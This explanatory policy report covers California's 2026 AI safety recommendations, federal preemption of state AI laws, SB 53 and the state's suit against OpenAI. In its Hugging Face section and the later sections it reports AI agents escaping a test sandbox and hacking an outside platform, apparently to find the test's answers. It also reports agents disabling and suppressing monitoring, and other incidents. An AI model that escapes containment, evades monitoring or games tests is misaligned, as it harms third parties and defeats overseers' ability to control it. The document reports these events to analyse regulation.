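# California's 2026 AI safety recommendations and the federal effort to override state AI laws

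## How federal law can override state law

In November 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, proposed binding safety rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and the Trump administration and some members of Congress have been trying since 2025 to stop states from writing AI laws of their own. Their main legal tool is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. (The Constitution also limits state laws directly, through the First Amendment and through the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that restricts state burdens on interstate trade even where Congress has not acted.)

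Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he revived parts of it in a September 2026 order, and the November recommendations grew out of that order. They would require independent safety testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Newsom asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling". Both terms come from preemption law. A federal floor would let California set stricter rules than the federal ones, while a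 federal ceiling would prevent it from doing so.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", even when state law conflicts with them. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, explains how courts apply the clause.

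In express preemption, the plainest form, Congress writes the override into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids any state law "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this wording stopped a state from enforcing guidelines on airfare advertising.

Courts can find field preemption without such a clause. They infer it where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. For example, Pennsylvania required foreign nationals to register with the state and carry an identity card. Federal law already had a complete registration scheme, so in 1941 the Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not enforce its own. Field preemption can block a state law even if it complements the federal one.

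Conflict preemption covers state laws that make it impossible to obey both governments or that obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. In the Court's example of impossibility, federal law forbids the sale of any avocado with more than 7 percent oil and state law forbids the sale of any with less than 8 percent, so nobody in that state can lawfully sell an avocado.

Field preemption would hurt California most, but it seems very hard to establish for now. The Supreme Court has warned against hastily inferring that Congress has taken over a field, and without a comprehensive AI statute there is little basis for that inference. Nuclear power shows what could happen if Congress passed one. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, yet in 1983 the Court upheld a California law that blocked new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because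 the state had acted on economic grounds. California could not defend Newsom's AI proposals that way, since safety is their only stated purpose.

In all these cases, judges ask what Congress intended. They have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to override the states' ordinary powers over health and safety. But the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it appeared to drop it for clauses that expressly preempt state law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since taken the view that the presumption no longer applies to such clauses. If Congress writes a preemption clause for AI, judges may not resolve its ambiguities in California's favor.

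### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

Suppose Congress gave AI developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident. One state already requires the report within 5 days, and another allows 30.

| State deadline | If the federal 15 days is a floor | If the federal 15 days is a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Stands: report due in 5 days | Gives way: report due in 15 days |
| 30 days | Gives way: report due in 15 days | Gives way: report due in 15 days |

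Some federal laws set a floor that states can exceed, while others override state rules. The federal law on electronic fund transfers sets a floor because it leaves in place any state law that gives consumers greater protection. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as a model of the same approach. But Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, write that Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution in 1967 and let only California, which had regulated first, seek a waiver.

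Ceilings often take the form of a ban on state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012, the Supreme Court applied that wording to hold that federal meat-inspection law displaced some of California's slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both sets. But the Court has read two statutes with such wording to allow state requirements that parallel the federal ones. Under this kind of ceiling, a state could probably enact its own 15-day deadline to match a federal one and let injured people sue over violations, even if federal law gave them no such right.

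If Congress set the 15-day deadline without addressing state law, a developer could comply with both laws by reporting within five days. A challenger would therefore have to argue that the state's 5-day deadline obstructs Congress's purpose. Honda won a similar argument in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints, and the Supreme Court held that state negligence claims over a missing driver's airbag would defeat the purpose of that choice. Eleven years later, the Court allowed a similar claim against Mazda over a seatbelt, because giving manufacturers a choice was not a significant federal aim in that case. Whether the 5-day deadline survived would thus depend on whether Congress had chosen 15 days as a considered balance or only as a minimum requirement. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called on the Court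 to abandon this kind of reasoning, though Adkins and colleagues described theirs as a minority view in 2023.

Congress can try to settle such questions in advance with a savings clause, a provision that lists the state laws a federal act leaves in force, but these clauses don't always protect state law. The car-safety statute in *Geier* had a clause saying that compliance with federal standards did not exempt anyone from liability under common law. The Court relied on that clause in deciding that the statute did not expressly preempt the airbag claims, but still found that it preempted them by implication. A federal AI act with only a general assurance about state law would leave California open to the same argument, so a clause that named the kinds of safety rules it preserved would protect the state much better.

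### Who has the power to preempt

Congress has the power to override state law, and uses it by passing statutes. It can regulate people and companies but cannot simply give orders to state legislatures. Fu and Phillips-Robins take this to mean that Congress may not bar states from a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors in that field. The test may be looser in practice. The federal airline statute is worded like an order to the states, but the Supreme Court treats it as giving airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state rules.

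It is unclear how a bare moratorium on state AI laws would fare under this test, since it would pause state authority without replacing it with a federal standard. Courts have not had to decide. The Senate struck a ten-year moratorium from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 1 July 2025. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) interprets that vote as a clear rejection of the idea.

A federal agency can also preempt state law. The Supreme Court confirmed in *City of New York v. FCC* (1988) that the "Laws of the United States" in the Supremacy Clause include regulations that an agency adopts under authority from a statute.

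That proviso decided the Supreme Court's *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had changed how telephone companies write off the cost of aging equipment, which affects the prices customers pay. In 1983 it ruled that states had to follow its method even when setting prices for in-state service, arguing in part that contrary state rules would frustrate its policy of increasing competition. The Court ruled against the FCC because the Communications Act denied it jurisdiction over in-state service, and the merits of its policy could not change that. Justice Brennan wrote that "an agency may not confer power upon itself."

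President Trump has told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The 1986 case is not a perfect match, since the decision depended on Congress having expressly denied the FCC jurisdiction. But Brennan's first reason was more general, that an agency has no power to act until Congress grants it. *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Sehgal, 2026), a slide deck for Vermont legislators, concludes that Congress has given the FCC no clear authority over AI development.

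A president's policy preference has even less force against a state law without a statute behind it. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Kansas had convicted three men who were not authorized to work in the United States of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax-withholding forms. The men argued, among other things, that such prosecutions could interfere with federal officials' priorities in enforcing immigration law. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, answered that any federal rule that overrides a state law must come from the Constitution or a valid act of Congress. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, he wrote, not to the "priorities or preferences of federal officers".

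A commentary on SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, calls that line dicta, meaning that the Court did not need it to decide the case, because federal authorities had helped with the prosecutions and supported Kansas. It also describes the line as a reply to *Arizona v. United States* (2012), in which the Court had struck down state immigration measures as obstacles to federal aims. These caveats matter less for AI, because the *Arizona* decision rested on detailed immigration statutes, and an administration that dislikes state AI laws has no comparable statutes to point to.

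### What an executive order can still do

Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is the administration's main move against state AI laws. The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that the order does not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any of these laws. But a president can instruct the executive branch to act in ways that put real pressure on a state.

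One way the federal government can try to override a state law is to sue. Since January 2026 the Justice Department has had an AI Litigation Task Force, which challenges state AI laws in court. Its lawyers need a legal ground that a judge will accept, and the president's disapproval of a law is not enough. In April 2026 the department moved to join a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI Act. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, report that the department's complaint relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. This is unsurprising, since the department had no federal AI statute to invoke.

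A president can also attach conditions to some federal grants, as far as the statutes behind them allow. Executive Order 14365 makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program. This condition does not invalidate those laws, so a state can keep its law if it gives up that money.

Finally, a president can ask agencies to use whatever powers they have. In this case, the agencies were slow to act. On 22 June 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, complained that the Commerce Department had still not published its evaluation of onerous state laws. The FCC was waiting for that evaluation because its own deadline runs from the publication date. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, was also late. On 1 July it voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement saying that federal law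 implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the reply of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Under the Louisiana case, whether the FTC can do so depends on the powers Congress gave it, chiefly the power to prohibit unfair and deceptive acts. Sehgal thinks this power probably does not displace state AI laws, unless a state required companies to do something unfair or deceptive. Independent testing or an emergency shutdown order seems unlikely to fit that exception.

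### Timeline

- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **1 July 2025:** The Senate strikes the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365.
- **9 January 2026:** Attorney General Pam Bondi establishes the AI Litigation Task Force.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House publishes its legislative framework for AI.
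- **24 April 2026:** The Justice Department moves to join xAI's suit against Colorado.
- **14 May 2026:** Colorado's governor signs a replacement for the state's AI Act.
- **1 July 2026:** The FTC seeks comment on its proposed policy statement.
- **September 2026:** Newsom orders state agencies to draft new AI safety rules.
- **18 November 2026:** Newsom releases the recommendations.

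## California's AI safety laws and its suit against OpenAI

When Newsom released his recommendations in November 2026, California already had a safety law for the companies that train the most capable AI models and two newer laws on AI auditing. All three came after Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, and none lets the state order a shutdown. California also has narrower AI laws, such as AB 2013, which requires developers to post information about their training data.

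### SB 1047 and the expert report of 2025

In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The bill would have required developers to have a way to shut down such a model completely before training it. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He did not criticize the shutdown requirement in that announcement.

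On the day of the veto, he also asked three experts to help the state design better rules: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025, their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which took no position on any bill but offered eight principles in a spirit of "trust but verify". The group thought the public knew too little about how companies build and test their models, so it favored more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, and legal safe harbors for outsiders who evaluate models. It also wanted a system for reporting incidents, since even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every serious harm.

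They thought lawmakers did not need to wait for that harm, because modeling, simulations and adversarial testing also count as evidence. They accepted that a law has to set a threshold, such as an amount of computing power, but wanted the state to be able to adjust or replace it as the technology changes.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put much of this into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047. The law firm Steptoe notes in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* that earlier proposals would have included a "kill switch" and third-party audits. SB 53 has neither. It requires companies to disclose a good deal, but it does not require anyone to check those disclosures, and it gives outside evaluators no safe harbor.

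### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), his office said that the federal government had failed to enact a sensible AI policy and that the law "fills this gap".

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under the law, a model is a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would therefore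 not have the heavier duties.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
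| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers models based on their size, an approach Newsom criticized in 2024. But its duties are much lighter, and its thresholds are easier to revisit. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the thresholds, and it must follow any federal definition that fits the act's purposes.

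Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of three kinds of model behavior: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A chatbot that harmed a single child, even fatally, would fall outside this definition.

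A large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities, protects its unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and manages the risks of using its models inside the company. It must review the framework at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A developer violates the act if it breaks its own framework. It also violates the act if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

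**Incident reports.** A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymized summary every year.

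The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass also counts. The only incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. So a developer would not have to tell the state if its model broke into another company's servers, as long as nobody got hurt, the damage was modest and the model did not deceive the developer.

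The act's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. A frontier developer may not silence or punish them for doing so. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. An engineer with other duties who reports the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

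**Penalties.** Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would not be fined under the act.

### What SB 53 leaves to the companies

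SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. Each company decides which capabilities are too dangerous, how to test for them and when a model is safe enough to release. The company must describe its approach to using outside assessors but doesn't have to hire any. No state official approves the company's safety framework, and the company can weaken it if it publishes its reasons by the deadline.

The act punishes a company for departing from what it wrote. This gives companies an incentive to write vague commitments, because precise and demanding ones carry more legal risk.

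The state's restraint is still defensible. The Legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The act turns those promises into obligations that the attorney general can enforce. Bommasani and colleagues also pointed out that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation in 2025. If the Legislature had written detailed tests into the statute that year, it could easily have chosen the wrong ones.

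### Where SB 53 gives way to federal rules

The act also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules, so that companies don't have to report the same incident under both state and federal rules. The federal document must set reporting standards that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require companies to report to California.

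A developer that wants to use the federal substitute declares this to the office. After that, following the federal rules counts as complying with California's reporting rules, and breaking the federal rules violates the California act. Federal guidance is usually not binding, but it would bind a developer that chose this route. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

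California in effect treats its own reporting rule as the minimum a federal rule must meet to replace it. A federal rule with a 15-day deadline would probably qualify, but one with a 30-day deadline probably would not. This weakens any complaint about duplicate paperwork for incident reports, but the act has no similar provision for safety frameworks or for the reports that accompany new models. Nor could it protect California from a federal law limiting how strict state rules can be.

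SB 53 also says that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, which adds little because the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect. The severability clause is more useful to the state because it keeps the act's other duties in force if a court strikes one down. The act also overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, even though California does not want Congress to limit state laws in a similar way.

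### The auditing laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to give the state qualified AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with the expertise to assess the safety of AI models. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state must set up the registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". Both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

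The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill, from July, that distinguished two standards. The minimum standard was for checking whether a system meets California law, and the advanced standard was for checking whether it substantially exceeds those requirements. The committee called the verification organizations "super-auditors" because they would be able to apply the advanced standard. Under the July version, a new seven-member commission would have written the standards. Under the signed law, the Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's administration, sets the criteria for the organizations.

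Neither law requires AI developers to hire an auditor or a designated organization, and organizations can choose whether to apply for designation. Under the July bill, failing to meet a published standard would not in itself make a company liable. The only firm prohibition applies to unregistered auditors and starts in 2029.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California would be creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still being developed, which could leave companies with a patchwork of rules. This objection has limited force while audits are voluntary, but it would matter much more if the state made them compulsory.

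Two of the companies most likely to face such audits were more welcoming. OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that third-party testing should develop gradually, because nobody yet knew what standards to test against. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing of frontier models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared this to aircraft regulation and said the government should be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators see a company's unredacted risk report and publish their own review of it, far more than any California law requires.

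### The Hugging Face attack and the September 2026 order

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in what should have been an isolated environment. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter the platform's servers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test and found that they had accessed five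 customer datasets.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report this. Nobody was killed or injured, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The best argument that OpenAI had to report it is that the agents deceived the company to get around its controls. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The state would still have to show that the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

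Newsom responded on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). He cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He blamed the president and congressional leaders for the lack of federal action.

The order speeds up implementation of the auditing laws. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for independent verification organizations. The agency also has a 1 December 2027 deadline, apparently for the auditor registry, which would then be due 13 months before the statutory deadline.

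Newsom also told the agency to send him recommendations by 16 November 2026 on changes to state law, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. It had to consider at least four:

- requiring every large frontier developer to have an independent verification organization on site for periodic audits
- requiring independent verification of the frameworks, reports and risk assessments that companies already have to produce
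- requiring a kill switch for frontier models
- expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents

The third item revived SB 1047's idea of a shutdown switch and added that an independent verification organization would have to check continually that the switch worked. According to the state's complaint, as cited by Boone, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The addition makes sense because a model with that ability might also be able to interfere with a shutdown mechanism.

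Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm about AI. The Hugging Face attack also weakened Newsom's main argument from 2024, that rules should depend on where people use a system and for what purpose. OpenAI's experimental models caused the damage during testing, before any customer could use them. A law limited to high-risk uses would not have covered them, but one based on a model's size and abilities could have.

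The order put no new duties on AI companies. Newsom can direct state agencies, but he needs the Legislature to amend SB 53, and he had raised the possibility of a special session to do that. He asked the agencies to examine whether the changes were technically feasible and likely to work, so the kill switch was still an open question in September. The November recommendations were the response to that request.

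### The state's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. Without waiting for new legislation, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, the day the recommendations were due.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the July attack was entirely foreseeable. He writes that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting with new ones. He says that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging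 Face told it about the attack.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public by saying it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own policies. The company acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If SB 53 had covered all loss-of-control incidents, the state would have been entitled to a report on each within 15 days and would not have needed a subpoena to learn how many there were.

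The complaint's caption cites two laws, neither of which was written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California's public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Under the nuisance law, the state claims that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

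Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted one violation by each of the two defendants for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count many more violations, for instance by treating every misleading statement separately. The orders would probably still affect OpenAI more than the penalties, since they could change how it tests its models.

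OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. These steps may persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they are a weaker defense against the deception claim, which depends largely on what OpenAI told the public before the attack.

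On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several other incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

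Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on generally applicable laws, which bind a restaurant or a bank as much as an AI company. The California Attorney General had already issued two legal advisories in 2025 on how existing state law applies to businesses that develop, sell or use AI. Federal bills to preempt state AI laws often exempt generally applicable laws through a savings clause, so Congress could preempt SB 53 without ending the suit.

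That protection may cover the deception claim better than the nuisance claim. The deception claim holds OpenAI to its own public statements, as the law would hold any other company. To end the nuisance, however, a judge might have to decide how OpenAI must contain its models during testing, and OpenAI could then argue that the state was regulating AI development through the courts. As *Geier* showed, a savings clause would not necessarily defeat that argument.

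## The November 2026 recommendations

On 18 November 2026 Newsom published an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, containing the recommendations he had ordered in September. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The recommendations do not bind AI companies unless the Legislature passes a bill adopting them and a governor signs it.

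The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the experts:

- Jason Goldman, a board member of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity and the first White House chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI
- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting director of the White House science office
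- Rob Reich of Stanford University, a former senior adviser to the United States AI Safety Institute

The experts who led Newsom's earlier working group are not on this list. In 2025 that group mainly wanted companies to disclose more, whereas the agency now wants the state to set and enforce rules.

Newsom released the report in Washington, D.C., according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). He accused President Trump of leaving AI regulation to the companies, "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", and contrasted California's plan with the federal government's voluntary approach.

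He also asked Congress and Trump to adopt the framework or treat it as a floor. With a federal floor, California could keep its own standards and shutdown power and add to them. If Congress instead copied the framework into federal law, a federal official would probably hold the shutdown power, and Congress could bar California from having its own. The state would then depend on the administration that Newsom accuses of leaving companies to police themselves.

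### The proposals and existing law

| Subject | California law in November 2026 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large frontier developers write their own and must follow them | The state sets minimum standards for all AI developers |
| Independent testing | Voluntary | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Mostly incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm | A wider range of incidents |
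| Containment | No required shutdown mechanism | Verified protocols for containing and shutting down models |
| Shutdown orders | No specific state power | The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Recursive self-improvement | No limit | The state can cap its development and use |

### Minimum safety standards

Under SB 53, each large developer decides how much risk is acceptable, but the agency wants the state to set a minimum. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, describes this proposal as state authority to create mandatory standards. His description, which appears in the Governor of California's collection of reactions, *What they are saying* (2026), suggests the Legislature would have a state body write the standards rather than put them in the statute.

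The 2025 working group identified the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation as a problem. Delegation would help because a state body can usually replace a bad test faster than the Legislature can amend a law. But legislators would have to vote on the bill without knowing how strict the standards would be.

The Government Operations Agency is an obvious candidate to write them, since it already sets the criteria for independent verification organizations under SB 813. A new regulator could also write them. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which gives the Legislature nonpartisan advice, describes a proposed initiative that would create an independent California AI Safety Commission to regulate frontier AI companies. Legislators included a commission in an earlier version of SB 813 but dropped it before the bill became law.

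It is also unclear how widely the standards would apply. Newsom's office says that "all AI companies" would have to follow them. Taken literally, that includes a five-person start-up that builds a scheduling app on another company's model. This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 veto of SB 1047, in which he objected to strict standards for basic functions. A bill could avoid the contradiction by giving small developers very light duties and keeping the demanding ones for companies that train frontier models.

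The agency wants to change which companies count as large. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party audits of frontier AI, says it agrees with the agency that heavy spending on AI research and development should be enough to make a company count as large, whatever its revenue. Low revenue would then no longer exempt a well-funded start-up that trained a frontier model from SB 53's heavier duties. The Legislature would still have to set the spending threshold.

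### Independent testing

The agency would make independent testing compulsory at every stage, and according to Woodside it wants evaluators embedded in the companies.

Testing during development matters because a check just before release would come too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal test. An embedded evaluator could have checked beforehand whether the test environment was really isolated, then monitored the agents during the test.

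According to AVERI, the plan would have the government set minimum standards and independent organizations verify that companies met them. Woodside adds that the state could require corrective action. A company that failed an assessment might therefore have to fix a specific weakness, such as an insecure test environment, without taking the whole model out of service.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, points out that the agency left the Legislature to decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them. A verifier that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the firms that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings. California could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a fee on developers.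 Bullock nevertheless finds it encouraging that the agency left these questions open.

A shortage of verifiers could also delay the plan. The agency does not have to publish its criteria for verification organizations until May 2027. If a testing requirement took effect before the state had designated any of these organizations, developers would have nobody qualified to hire. Legislators could avoid this by starting the requirement a fixed number of months after the first designations.

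### Incident reports

The agency wants companies to report more safety incidents. Newsom had asked it in September to consider loss-of-control incidents in particular. His November announcement cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Bullock called the proposal very close to what he would have recommended, but warned that a lot depends on the wording of the eventual bill.

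The wording is difficult because AI agents often do small things that nobody asked for. If a company had to report every departure from instructions, the Office of Emergency Services could receive so many reports that it missed the serious ones. But if the law covered only agents that reached an outside computer, it would leave out an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring. A list of specific events would probably work better than a general phrase such as "loss of control". It could include escaping a test environment, entering another organization's systems without permission and interfering with monitoring, whether or not anyone was harmed.

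### Containment and shutdown orders

The agency recommends that companies develop verified protocols for containing their models and shutting them down. The state could then order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 would also have required a shutdown mechanism, but letting state officials order its use goes further. Without that power, the attorney general has to ask a judge for an order, as he has in the suit against OpenAI.

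Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) says that officials could order the shutdown of systems "they deem dangerous". A bill would have to specify which official decides that a system is dangerous and on what evidence, how long a shutdown order lasts, and how a company can appeal it.

It would also have to define an emergency. One option is SB 53's trigger for 24-hour reports, an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Using that trigger for shutdown orders would limit officials' discretion, but it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which endangered computers and data. A trigger that included continuing break-ins to outside systems would have covered it.

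"Shutdown" could mean things such as cutting off customers, stopping a company's internal use of a model or halting a training run. An order to cut off customers would not have stopped the July attack, because the agents were running inside OpenAI. If a developer has published a model's weights, no order to that developer can remove the copies on other people's computers.

Officials also need to learn about an emergency while they can still stop it. OpenAI took days to learn that it had lost control in July, so a 24-hour reporting deadline that started at discovery would have been too late. Embedded evaluators who reported directly to the state might have alerted officials sooner, so the shutdown power would probably work much better alongside the testing proposal than alone.

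Bullock thought the agency made useful points about how emergency shutdown powers should work, though he had expected the "kill switch" idea to be silly or useless.

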